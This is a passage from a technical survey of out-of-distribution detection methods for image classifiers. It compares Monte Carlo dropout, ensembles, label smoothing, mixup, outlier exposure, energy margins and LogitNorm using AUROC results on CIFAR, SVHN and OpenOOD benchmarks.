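Monte Carlo dropout continues to drop units at random after training. It passes each image through the network several times and averages the softmax probabilities. If one of two passes gives "ship" a probability of 0.98 and the other gives "truck" 0.98, the average is about 0.5 for each class. An in-distribution image that gets 0.98 for the same class on every pass keeps its high score.

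Averaging the logits over dropout passes does not help if dropout acts only on the penultimate features. The logits are linear in those features, so their average approaches the ordinary logits as the number of passes grows. Averaging can therefore improve the maximum logit score only if dropout is applied in earlier layers.

Berger and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. All their classifiers used dropout in training, so the comparison isolates its use at test time. The figures are percentages:

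| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, MSP | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Single network, temperature of 1,000 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Ensemble | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| ODIN | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 98.4 | 95.2 |

Monte Carlo dropout raises AUROC by 0.6 points over MSP, while a high temperature alone raises it by 1.2 points without extra forward passes. Weight decay should keep this network's mean logit almost constant, so using the maximum logit as the detection score probably also gives an AUROC of about 95.1%, slightly more than Monte Carlo dropout.

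The ranking of the methods varied with the data. In one of two chest X-ray tests, Monte Carlo dropout raised AUROC from 45.8% to 51.9%, while the ensemble lowered it to 44.5%. In the other test, the ensemble did slightly better than dropout.

### The VOLTA figures

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. With a small convolutional network, Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 80.2% for the energy score and 77.7% for a temperature-scaled softmax. Only the Monte Carlo dropout network was trained with dropout, so this comparison does not separate the effect of dropout in training from its effect at test time.

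Their ablation study comes closer to doing so. Their own classifier, which works on features from a pretrained ResNet-18, reached an AUROC of 83.3% with dropout sampling at test time and 83.1% with a single ordinary pass, so sampling added almost nothing. If the same holds for the small convolutional network, most of its advantage came from training with dropout or from the choice of score.

But the paper has inconsistencies that make differences of a few points hard to trust:

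- The main table gives VOLTA an AUROC of 80.2%, while the ablation study gives the full model 83.3%. The paper describes that full model in two different ways, once as the simplified classifier and once with several extra losses.
- The text gives Monte Carlo dropout a calibration error above 0.04, but the table lists 0.0185. (Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.)
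- For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the text calls VOLTA's 84.7% "second only to" a rival's 83.1%, which is lower.

The AUROC and FPR95 columns also seem inconsistent. Most ROC curves are concave, and a concave curve with an FPR95 of F must have an AUROC of at least 0.975 − F/2. For Monte Carlo dropout, F is 0.245, so the AUROC should be at least 85.3%, but the table lists 84.2%. All ten methods in the table fall below this limit. A non-concave curve can do so, but it would be odd for every method to have one.

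### Ensembles and perturbed copies

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random initialisations. The networks all learn to classify the training images, but they may respond differently to images unlike those in the training set. This makes an ensemble a useful comparison for Monte Carlo dropout, which is meant to produce similar disagreement from a single network.

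*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) instead creates the disagreement by adding random noise to the weights of one hidden layer, then refitting the next layer so that its outputs on 1,024 training images stay close to the originals. Repeating this gives 50 altered copies of one network. The copies agree on familiar images, but the correction may fail on unfamiliar ones.

These are AUROCs in per cent for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over the OpenOOD groups:

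| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy with clipped features (ReAct) | 95.77 | 88.63 | 92.50 |
| SWAG, sampled weights | 95.37 | 90.03 | 94.19 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.56 | 91.10 | 94.63 |
| Perturb and Correct | 95.59 | 91.55 | 95.09 |

On the near-OOD group, Perturb and Correct beats the ensemble by a small margin, but one larger than the spread between runs (0.13 points for Perturb and Correct and 0.03 for the ensemble). On the far-OOD group, the margin is about the size of that spread. The comparison sets 50 altered copies against five trained networks, so it does not show that altered copies are better in equal numbers. The copies do save training time. Training the base network took 8,010 seconds and making the copies took at most about 100 more, while training 50 separate networks would take about 400,000. At test time, 50 copies are as slow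 as 50 networks.

In an ImageNet ablation with a pretrained Vision Transformer, Quint measured a near-OOD AUROC of 73.5% for MSP, 72.5% for noisy copies without the correction and 76.5% with it. Random disagreement therefore helped only when the method suppressed it on familiar images. This is also relevant to dropout, which has no such correction step, although a network trained with dropout does learn to tolerate the noise. With a language model on banking queries, Monte Carlo dropout reached 91.7% against the nearest OOD set, slightly below the plain energy score at 92.9%.

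### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation addresses a different weakness, the tendency of a classifier to give very different images almost the same features. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The method estimates this value during training and scales the matrix down whenever the value exceeds a chosen limit.

In a residual network, the limit can also prevent collapse. A block outputs f(x) = x + g(x), where g is its learned part. If g can stretch differences by at most a factor c below 1, then for any two inputs x and x′:

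(1 − c) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

The left-hand inequality keeps the features of different inputs apart. An ordinary classifier has no such constraint, so Li and colleagues' network could give dogs and cats nearly the same features.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, eight blocks could shrink a difference to 0.4% of its size, and with c of 1 or more the lower limit disappears. The guarantee also cannot hold for a whole ResNet-18, which turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image into 512 features and so must map some different images to the same features. Pixel distance between images is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity, since moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change the image more than replacing its head.

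Even when features preserve distances, a linear last layer can give a very high logit to a feature vector far from all the training data, as in the ReLU argument of Hein and colleagues. Methods that use spectral normalisation therefore also change the score. Quint describes SNGP as combining spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output layer, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax for classification but fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and uses the density to detect OOD images.

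A high AUROC for DDU on SVHN would not show that spectral normalisation was responsible. In Berger and colleagues' comparison, the Mahalanobis detector, which also fits Gaussians to features, reached 98.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN without spectral normalisation. To measure its effect on logits, one would train the same network with and without it and score both by the maximum logit.

Such constraints can also make training harder. DUQ, a related method, penalises gradients to prevent the same collapse. Berger and colleagues reproduced its published results with a ResNet-50, but on their wide ResNet training was unstable and performance stayed poor.

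### Whether better classifiers are better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues argued in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that a network's accuracy on its known classes correlates strongly with its ability to detect unknown ones. They improved both with longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, and recommended the maximum logit as the detection score. If they are right, any regularisation that raises accuracy should also help detection.

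Lee and Kang's six CIFAR-100 architectures all had the same training recipe, so they can be used to test the claim. Calculated from the results given earlier, the correlation between accuracy and the AUROC of the maximum logit is 0.94 against CIFAR-10 and 0.71 against SVHN. With only six networks, a 95% interval for the SVHN correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. Without the two least accurate networks, the correlations are 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and −0.55 for SVHN. The claim therefore fits the near-OOD pair well, but the SVHN correlation mostly reflects the difference between weak networks and good ones.

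Accuracy and AUROC are correlated partly because misclassified ID images tend to get low scores. In the earlier illustration, with AUROCs of 89% for correctly classified images and 50% for misclassified ones, each extra point of accuracy would add 0.39 points of AUROC. Across Lee and Kang's networks, the fitted gain against CIFAR-10 is about 1.1 points per point of accuracy. The more accurate architectures probably also have features that separate ID from OOD images better.

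Higher accuracy can raise the AUROC of CIFAR-10 networks only slightly. In the same illustration, correcting every error of a network with 95% accuracy would add about two points. Berger and colleagues' ensemble was 0.2 points more accurate than the single network, but its AUROC was 2.1 points higher, so fewer errors can explain only a small part of the improvement.

Accuracy can also fall without AUROC falling. In Ray and Srivastava's ablation, a shallower encoder lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.6% and left AUROC unchanged at 83.3%. In the scaled-cosine paper, switching to cosine scores lowered the CIFAR-100 wide ResNet's accuracy by 2.5 points but raised its AUROC against SVHN from 79.8% to 97.5%. This result shows that a less accurate network can be the better detector, but it does not contradict a claim about the maximum logit, because the switch changed the score as well as the training.

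Lee and Kang's two ImageNet checkpoints are a more direct counterexample. They share an architecture, but the maximum logit's AUROC was more than ten points lower with the newer training recipe, even though engineers normally adopt new recipes because they raise accuracy. The correlation across architectures trained with one recipe therefore does not carry over to changes in the recipe, such as a different regulariser.

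## Label smoothing, mixup and training on outliers

Ordinary training gives every image a one-hot target, with probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing moves a little of that probability to the wrong classes. Mixup blends two training images and blends their targets in the same proportion. Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes, each with a target that gives every known class equal probability. Softer targets change the logits of familiar images, unfamiliar images, or both, and detection improves only if the change moves the two groups further apart.

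### Label smoothing and the finite logit gap

With a one-hot target, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit moves away from the others, and only weight decay or the end of training stops it. Smoothing with strength α sets the target for the correct class to 1 − α + α/K and the target for each wrong class to α/K. Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so the best gap between the correct logit and the others is:

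gap = log[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)] = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, so the optimal gap between the correct logit and the rest is ln 91, or about 4.5. For 100 classes it is ln 901, or about 6.8. With smoothed labels, widening the gap past the optimum raises the loss, from 0.50 at 4.5 to 0.72 at 8 in the ten-class case. If the mean logit is zero, the maximum logit at the ten-class optimum is 4.1, less than half the 9.0 of the idealised network whose logits were limited only by weight decay.

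Smaller logits alone do not harm AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But the smoothed loss trains the network to produce a logit gap of 4.5 on training images and does not constrain the gap on OOD images, which could be larger. Suppose an OOD image has a gap of 6, which gives it a top probability of 0.98. It would rank low among ID images with the ordinary gap of 10, but above nearly all ID images if label smoothing had reduced their top probability to 0.91.

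### Effects on the logit scores

In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) found that label smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength they tested, and lowered it further as the strength rose. They trained wide residual networks (WRN-40-2) on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As OOD sets they used MNIST, FashionMNIST, LSUN scenes and Tiny ImageNet, plus SVHN for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN network. They plot the AUROCs without listing them, so the size of each drop can only be estimated. For the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks, the decline became steep once the smoothing strength passed the value that minimised calibration error. At that value, smoothing had raised accuracy on all three datasets even though it had lowered AUROC.

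This seems to contradict Vaze and colleagues, but they combined label smoothing with several other changes, so their improvement cannot be attributed to label smoothing alone. Lee and Cheon do not name their detection score, which was probably MSP.

Their first explanation starts from another way of writing the smoothed loss. With q for the one-hot target, U for equal probabilities and H for cross-entropy:

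loss = (1 − α) H(q, p) + α H(U, p)

Outlier exposure applies the second term to outliers. Smoothing applies it to the training images, so it teaches the network to treat them slightly like outliers. This may harm detection, but only if smoothing lowers confidence on OOD images by less than on ID images, because AUROC compares the two.

Their second explanation is that it matters how a target divides probability among the wrong classes. They tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns from a mixture of the true label and a teacher network's output probabilities. The teacher had trained on Tiny ImageNet outliers, while the student saw only ID images. On SVHN the teacher's AUROC was 94.19% and the student's was 94.50%. A DenseNet student reached 94.19%. The CIFAR-100 student's accuracy was 76.80%, compared with 75.58% for its teacher and 76.63% for a network trained without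 outliers. Soft targets can therefore carry useful information about unfamiliar images. The equal shares in label smoothing carry none, because they don't depend on whether a particular cat looks like a dog.

A gradient analysis gives a more specific account. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, subtract the gradient of the ordinary loss from that of the smoothed loss. For the logit of class k, the difference is:

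α (π_k − 1/K)

Here π_k is the true probability that the image belongs to class k. For the top class, π_k equals 1 minus the probability that the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing pulls down the maximum logit with a strength of 0.088 for an image with a 2% chance of error, and 0.03 for an image with a 60% chance. Smoothing therefore suppresses the maximum logit less when the network is more likely to be wrong.

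This result concerns misclassified images of known classes, and Xia and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs and street scenes. It does not transfer directly to OOD images, which have no true probability for any known class and are not used in training. Label smoothing can affect their logits only by changing the weights that the network applies to all images.

In an experiment closer to the OOD case, they mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and kept the 10% of images with the highest MSP. With ordinary labels, 1,148 sketches were kept, and the network had misclassified 6.4% of them. With label smoothing, the number of sketches rose to 1,666 at α = 0.1, with 17.8% misclassified, and to 2,362 at α = 0.3, with 27.4% misclassified. The sketches are still in-distribution because they show known classes, but they look unlike the training images, and smoothing moved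 more of them into the top 10% by MSP.

Xia and colleagues also compared correct and wrong predictions with the same MSP. Under smoothing, the wrong ones had higher maximum logits on average, while under ordinary training the two groups were about equal. Dividing the logits by their norm after training largely repaired the ranking. If OOD images behave like wrong predictions, smoothing should harm detection with the maximum logit and the energy score more than with MSP, because at a fixed MSP both scores rise with the size of the logits. The AUROC of Lee and Kang's newer ImageNet checkpoint fits this pattern, having fallen least for MSP and most for energy. Xia and colleagues note that public ImageNet recipes often use label smoothing by default. Smoothing may therefore have contributed to these drops, although new recipes usually change several things at once.

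### Smoothing and feature distances

Label smoothing can help a detector that uses distances rather than the size of the logits. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier observation that smoothing draws each class's features into tight clusters. It proposes that smoothing moves ID images towards the training data faster than it moves OOD images.

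Suppose an ID image lies at a distance of 2 from its nearest training image and an OOD image at a distance of 1.5, so a distance score ranks them wrongly. If label smoothing multiplies the first distance by 0.3 and the second by 0.6, they become 0.6 and 0.9, and the score ranks them correctly. Bahri and colleagues prove a version of this, but they assume the unequal contraction, so it needs experimental support.

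Their score takes the distance to the nearest training image in each of several layers, divides it by the typical distance for that layer, and averages the results. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained for ten epochs with α = 0 or 0.1. These are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Training set | OOD set | Distance, ordinary labels | Distance, smoothed labels | MSP |
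|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 85.5 | 82.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 75.5 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.4 | 38.1 | 72.5 |

Label smoothing raised the distance score's AUROC by 12 to 13 points for the network trained on SVHN, taking it from well below MSP to above it. For the CIFAR-10 network, smoothing added 2.5 points against CIFAR-100 and nothing against SVHN. The distance score is worse than chance against SVHN because SVHN images lay closer to the CIFAR-10 training images than new CIFAR-10 images did. A stronger network may not behave this way. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks, which are trained on ordinary labels, nearest-neighbour distance beats the maximum logit on both the near and far out-of-distribution groups.

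The table has only one MSP column, so it does not show how smoothing affected MSP in the same networks. The two findings are still compatible, because smoothing gathers ID images around one pattern of logits for each class. An OOD image whose top logit is higher than in that pattern looks more like an ID image when scored by maximum logit, but less like one when scored by distance, which increases with deviation from the pattern in either direction.

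### Mixup

Mixup softens the targets of blended images and leaves those of real images alone. It draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, usually from a beta distribution, and trains on:

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

In mixup, a blend of 70% ship and 30% cat gets a target of 0.7 for ship and 0.3 for cat. RegMixup, a later variant, adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unblended images, so the network is also trained to classify those images with full confidence.

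Mixup could help detection if unfamiliar images resemble blends, since the network learns to give blends a lower top probability. But the target does not fix the size of the logits. For a blend of 70% ship and 30% cat, logits of 10 for ship, 9.15 for cat and 0 for every other class match the target almost exactly, and the maximum logit can be as high as for a clear photograph of a ship. MSP should therefore benefit more directly than the maximum logit or energy. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that mixup can also blur the boundaries between ID classes too much.

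Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested an unusual form of mixup on ResNet-34 networks. They blended only images of the same class, so the targets stayed one-hot, and added an extra class trained on random noise. With SVHN as the OOD set, they report these AUROCs in per cent:

| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, mixup |
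|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.21 | 90.30 | 75.79 | 74.24 |
| ODIN | 97.19 | 93.46 | 89.34 | 74.64 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.67 | 97.94 | 98.13 | 96.82 |

Against SVHN, five of the six comparisons favoured ordinary training, and ODIN lost almost 15 points on CIFAR-100 with mixup. Against Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, mixup did better for every score and network except ODIN on CIFAR-100, which lost 8.1 and 6.5 points. MSP on CIFAR-100 gained 5.5 and 7.0. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that mixup may suit detectors better, which fits most of the results on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN but not those on SVHN. They give no standard deviations. The noise class also changed along with the blending, so the two effects cannot be separated. Because the targets stayed one-hot, the results are also poor evidence about standard mixup or RegMixup.

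Mixture outlier exposure (MixOE) is closer to standard mixup, because its targets are soft. It blends an ID image with an outlier, and blends the image's one-hot target with equal probabilities for all ten classes. An image that is 70% ship therefore gets 0.73 for ship and 0.03 for each of the other nine classes. Its results belong with those of outlier exposure.

### Outlier exposure and the size of the logits

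Outlier exposure trains on labelled ID images and unlabelled outliers together. With x_in and x_out for the two kinds of image, the loss is:

loss = H(y, p(x_in)) + λ H(U, p(x_out))

The weight λ balances the two terms. Writing out the second one shows what it asks of the logits:

H(U, p) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − (1/K) Σ_k z_k

This loss is the energy score minus the mean logit. Its minimum is log K, reached whenever all the logits are equal. Ten logits of 0 and ten logits of 10 both give a loss of 2.30. In the second case MSP is 0.1, its minimum, but the maximum logit is 10 and the energy score is 12.3. An outlier can therefore minimize the loss and still get maximum logit and energy scores typical of in-distribution data, because both depend on the level of the logits. According to the fine-grained mixture paper, outlier exposure leaves the logits of outliers close to zero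 or constant across classes, which covers both cases.

In most networks, weight decay probably prevents an outlier's logits from being equal but large. The gradient of the outlier term with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, and these gradients sum to zero over the classes, as they do for ordinary cross-entropy, so the argument about the mean logit still holds. If decay keeps that mean near zero, equal logits must all be near zero, and the maximum logit of an outlier falls along with its MSP.

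Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, applied several scores to a CIFAR-100 network trained with outlier exposure. Energy reached 88.42% on the near group and 84.10% on the far group, compared with 88.30% and 81.41% for MSP. This is some evidence that the logits of unfamiliar images had not settled at a high common level, because energy should then have done worse than MSP.

### Energy margins

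Liu and colleagues put the level of the logits into the loss. Written in terms of the energy score S, their extra loss is:

L = [max(0, m_in − S(x_in))]² + [max(0, S(x_out) − m_out)]²

They chose m_in = 23 for CIFAR-10 and 27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = 5 for both, and added 0.1L to the cross-entropy. An outlier with ten logits of 10 has a score of 12.3 and a penalty of (12.3 − 5)² = 53, and the gradient lowers all its logits. An outlier with ten logits of 0 has a score of 2.3, which is below m_out, so it has no penalty.

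The larger change is on the ID side. The CIFAR-10 photograph that Liu and colleagues use as an example had a score of 11.19 before this training, so its penalty would be about 139. The network can raise the score by widening the gap between the largest logit and the others. It can also raise all ten logits together, because the gradients of L do not sum to zero over the classes. In that case, the mean logit no longer stays near zero, and scores that subtract the mean, such as LogitGap with all the classes, lose part of the signal.

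Liu and colleagues fine-tuned trained wide residual networks for ten epochs, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. These are AUROCs in per cent:

| Pair | MSP, no outliers | Energy, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 91.89 | 90.96 | 98.63 | 99.41 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 71.44 | 73.99 | 86.66 | 95.40 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 97.10 | 98.23 | 99.50 | 99.90 |

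Both kinds of training help on every pair. Energy margins do much better than outlier exposure only on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the gap is almost nine points. The two methods seem to differ in score as well as loss, with MSP used for outlier exposure and energy for energy margins. In Wan and colleagues' network, changing the score alone added 2.7 points on the far group, so the change of score may explain part of the nine-point gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Accuracy changed little, with the CIFAR-100 error rising from 24.04% to 24.58%.

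### AOE

Wan and colleagues object to equal targets for a different reason. A school bus is not a CIFAR-10 truck, but it looks more like a truck than like a frog, and equal targets train the network to ignore that resemblance. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), uses the network's own prediction for the outlier as the target, softened by a temperature T:

q_T = softmax(z / T)

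If the bus has logits of 4 for truck, 2 for automobile and 0 for the other eight classes, the network gives truck a probability of 0.78. Ordinary outlier exposure sets the target at 0.10. At T = 2, AOE sets it at 0.41, with 0.15 for automobile and 0.06 for each of the rest. The network learns T along with its weights, and the loss on outliers has two parts, where D is a divergence between probability vectors:

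D(q_T, U) + D(p, q_T)

The first part pushes the softened target towards equal probabilities, and the second pulls the prediction towards the target. In their tests, T moved to between 1.5 and 2, then gradually decreased towards the end of training.

Both parts reach zero only when all the outlier's logits are equal, so AOE has the same optimum on outliers as plain outlier exposure. AOE pushes the logits toward that optimum more gently, which matters because the network uses the same weights for outliers and ID images. Wan and colleagues offer a theorem to show that the gentler push is better, but it only gives an upper bound on the difference between the average ID and OOD scores. That bound is lower under equal targets, which does not prove that the difference itself is smaller, and it includes a remainder of unstated size. The case for AOE therefore rests on its measured AUROCs.

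### Results on the OpenOOD benchmark

In OpenOOD, outlier exposure has an AUROC of 94.82% on the near group and 96.00% on the far group for CIFAR-10, and 88.30% and 81.41% for CIFAR-100. All four results beat the plain MSP baseline by 4 to 8 points. Joint training with AOE gives 95.64% and 97.04% for CIFAR-10, and 88.32% and 86.04% for CIFAR-100.

Wan and colleagues also list each pair separately. The table adds two other methods that make the outliers harder. DOE does this by transforming the model, and DAL by searching for the worst case near the outlier distribution. The first row is the OpenOOD baseline, and all values are AUROCs in per cent.

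| Training | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 87.19 | 91.46 | 78.47 | 78.42 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.54 | 99.60 | 76.70 | 84.37 |
| MixOE | 87.47 | 93.82 | 78.17 | 72.28 |
| DOE | 92.63 | 99.20 | 75.47 | 95.73 |
| DAL | 91.89 | 99.10 | 73.08 | 97.12 |
| AOE | 91.68 | 99.84 | 76.76 | 95.76 |

For CIFAR-10 networks, every method improves on the baseline for both pairs, though MixOE does so only slightly. No method improves on the baseline for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. DAL has the best result in the last column and the worst in the second-to-last. For CIFAR-100 networks, MixOE has the smallest drop in AUROC against CIFAR-10, perhaps because it trains on blends rather than pure outliers, but it drops six points against SVHN.

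AOE's clearest gain over outlier exposure is the 11 points on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, which accounts for about 60% of its gain on the far group. This result may overstate AOE's advantage. The averages for outlier exposure on ResNet-18 are the same as OpenOOD's, so Wan and colleagues probably took them from the benchmark and trained only AOE themselves. Differences in training code alone can move AUROC on SVHN by a few points. On the two other architectures they compared, AOE led on the far group by 0.8 points with a wide residual network and 0.9 with a DenseNet.

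A control experiment also weakens the explanation. Wan and colleagues replaced the outliers' targets with random labels, which contain no information about which class an outlier resembles. Random soft labels still raised the CIFAR-100 far-group AUROC from 81.41% to 84.11%, more than half of AOE's improvement, and random one-hot labels raised it to 83.60%. AOE scored 1.9 points higher than random soft labels, but this difference could be chance because the standard deviation with random soft labels was 2.2 points.

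### The choice of training outliers

The near-group averages depend heavily on where the training outliers come from. OpenOOD takes them from Tiny ImageNet-597, which shares no classes with the CIFAR sets or the OOD test sets. But half of the near group is Tiny ImageNet, and it and Tiny ImageNet-597 both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs. For the CIFAR-100 network, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 82.07% to 99.89% and lowered it on CIFAR-10, the other half of the near group, from 78.47% to 76.70%. The whole eight-point gain in the near-group average therefore comes from the test set that shares its source with the training outliers. For CIFAR-10 networks, Tiny ImageNet accounts for about three-quarters of the gain.

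An AUROC of 99.89% is hard to explain by image content. The same network misclassifies almost a quarter of the CIFAR-100 test images, yet it separates unfamiliar Tiny ImageNet objects from CIFAR objects almost perfectly. It is more likely picking up traces of how each collection was resized or compressed. This would also explain why CIFAR-10 became harder to detect, since both CIFAR sets come from the same collection and share its traces. Lee and Kang describe a similar effect, which they call inflation, in a small fitted detector rather than a whole network.

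Detection by Lee and Cheon's networks also depends on which outliers they trained on. A teacher network trained on Tiny ImageNet outliers reached 99.99% on Tiny ImageNet but only 84.28% on MNIST. Adding MNIST to the outliers made detection almost perfect on all their test sets, though the network had then trained on two of them. Lee and Cheon call such training unrealistic because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar image in advance.

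Liu and colleagues drew their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of the CIFAR images, so a network cannot easily tell the outliers from ID images by their format. With energy margins, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 87% to 94%. But Liu and colleagues describe removing the images that appear in the CIFAR sets. If they removed only those exact images, other photographs of CIFAR-100 classes such as wolves, tractors and bicycles stayed among the outliers, and the network was trained on classes that the test treats as unknown.

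Wan and colleagues tried two more outlier sources for CIFAR-100 networks, 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images and a set drawn from ImageNet. AOE outperformed outlier exposure with both, though adding outliers did not always help. They expect AOE's advantage to shrink when the outliers look nothing like the known classes, because its targets then become nearly equal. A cleaner test of any of these methods on the near pair would take outliers from the same source as the CIFAR images, remove every class that occurs in the OOD test set, and compare the result with training on Tiny ImageNet-597.

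## Losses that fix the size of the logits

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits are scaled up, even after the network classifies a training image correctly. Outlier exposure and energy margins control the logits of unfamiliar images by training on such images. Other losses use only in-distribution images and change how the size of the logits affects the loss.

Take logits of 2, 1 and −3, and multiply all three by 3:

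| Logits | Length | Top probability | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −3 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 6, 3, −9 | 11.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Both rows predict class 1. If class 1 is correct, scaling up the logits cuts the loss by 85%, although the network has learned nothing new about the image. If class 1 is wrong, scaling them up raises the loss. Late in training, a CIFAR network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so training mostly pushes the logit vectors to become longer, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared logits.

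In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tracked the length of the logit vector in a wide residual network (WRN-40-2) trained on CIFAR-10. The length grew during training for both SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, reaching averages of 10.91 and 12.80 respectively. They attribute the high softmax probabilities that unfamiliar images receive to this growth. If the length grew by the same factor for every image, the AUROC of the maximum logit would not change. Detection suffers because the two lengths end up so close together.

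### LogitNorm step by step

Their loss, LogitNorm, removes the reward for stretching in three steps:

1. Compute the length of the logit vector, ‖z‖ = √(Σ_k z_k²).
2. Divide every logit by this length and by a fixed temperature τ, giving z̃_k = z_k / (τ‖z‖).
3. Apply the ordinary softmax and cross-entropy to the z̃_k.

With τ = 0.04, the value for CIFAR-10, both rows of the table become 13.4, 6.7 and −20.0 and have the same loss, 0.001. The network can now lower its loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector, that is, the proportions between the logits.

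The name may suggest that LogitNorm trains with small logits, but after the division every vector has length 1/τ = 25, about twice the average in the ordinary network. A small τ is necessary. With ten classes and τ = 1, the top logit could exceed nine equal others by at most 1.05, and the loss could never fall below 1.42. (Wei and colleagues prove a looser limit of 0.80, which assumes one logit at 1 and the rest at −1, too long a vector for a length of 1.)

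LogitNorm also constrains the average logit, which cross-entropy leaves free. Adding 10 to each of the logits 4, 1 and 0 makes the vector about five times as long, so dividing by its length shrinks the gaps between the logits. The top logit's normalised lead over the second falls from 18.2 to 3.7. For correctly classified images, the gradient therefore pushes the average logit towards zero even without weight decay.

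### What the score measures after training

At test time, Wei and colleagues apply the softmax to the raw logits, without dividing by their length, and use the top probability as the score. The score therefore depends on the length of the logits, even though the training loss does not. On their CIFAR-10 network, the average length is 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for SVHN images, a ratio of three to one, compared with 1.2 to one after ordinary training.

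With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.48 limits the top probability to 0.35, and one of length 0.49 limits it to 0.16. The network's confidence on familiar images is therefore much too low. It is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of about 28%, which gives a calibration error of 67%. This miscalibration does not affect AUROC. Rescaling the logits afterwards with one fitted temperature reduces the calibration error to 0.41%.

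Shortening the logits alone does not have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on logit length to ordinary cross-entropy, the average length fell almost equally for both datasets, to 1.90 for CIFAR-10 and 1.74 for SVHN, and the AUROC on SVHN was only 71.87%.

The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five runs, with SVHN as the OOD set. GradNorm is the gradient-based score that was close to chance on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks.

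| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.48 | 98.47 | 78.62 | 92.48 |
| Energy | 95.70 | 97.73 | 79.41 | 89.58 |
| ODIN | 82.98 | 98.29 | 79.60 | 92.59 |
| GradNorm | 76.75 | 98.91 | 54.65 | 93.21 |

LogitNorm improves all four scores on both networks. It also moves MSP ahead of energy, which did better after ordinary training.

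The energy results need care because Wei and colleagues changed the energy temperature for the LogitNorm networks, to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. For small logits and a temperature of 1, a series expansion gives an energy score of roughly log K plus the mean logit plus half the variance of the logits. At the average lengths above, half the variance is about 0.11 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.01 for SVHN images. A small shift in the mean logit could hide this difference, which may explain the change in temperature.

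At these low temperatures, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most 0.23 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CIFAR-100. Wei and colleagues do not report the maximum logit's AUROC, but it should be close to the energy score's, so slightly below MSP on CIFAR-10 and about three points below it on CIFAR-100. When logit vectors are this short, MSP ranks images roughly by the maximum logit minus the mean logit. The two scores may differ because training does not keep the mean logit of SVHN images at zero.

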